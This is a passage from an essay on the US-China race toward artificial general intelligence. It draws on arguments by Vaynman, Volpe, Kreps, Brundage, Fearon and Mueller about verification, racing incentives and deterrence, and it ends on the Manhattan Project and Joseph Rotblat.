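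Restraint may also be impossible to verify. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Its civilian and military uses are so mixed that inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. The history of the biological weapons treaty shows that a rival may cheat when nobody can inspect. Bessent makes the more immediate argument that Chinese models already help people carry out cyberattacks and that more capable American models are the best defence.

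Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, goes further in the same collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is to artificial general intelligence, because each may panic over a rumour. She argues that a faster and more open race could shorten that period and give both sides more consistent expectations. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, replies that speed is the problem, because companies under pressure already neglect safety and the consequences of that neglect grow as the systems improve. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which racing governments have little reason to provide.

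The case for racing is weaker if coming second would be tolerable. James Fearon, another contributor, argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a perfect defence against them. A nuclear-armed country that lost the AI race could therefore still deter an invasion. The first payoff table values coming second at 20. If a state valued it at more than about 64, it would stop matching a racing rival, though the rival would still want to race. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a government that wrongly expects to lose everything may race or attack anyway. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, players who expected the country that came first to keep its advantage chose the most aggressive policies.

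A lead also makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to slow down and use up some of it. Bessent's statement that the United States must stay ahead leaves open how large a lead would be enough and what the country would do with the extra time. If Chinese companies are only months behind, as many American officials believe, there may be very little extra time.

The Allies had strong reason to race for the atomic bomb in 1940, when Frisch and Peierls could not rule out a German one. In November 1944 an Allied mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed, and Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist known to have left because the threat of a German bomb had gone.
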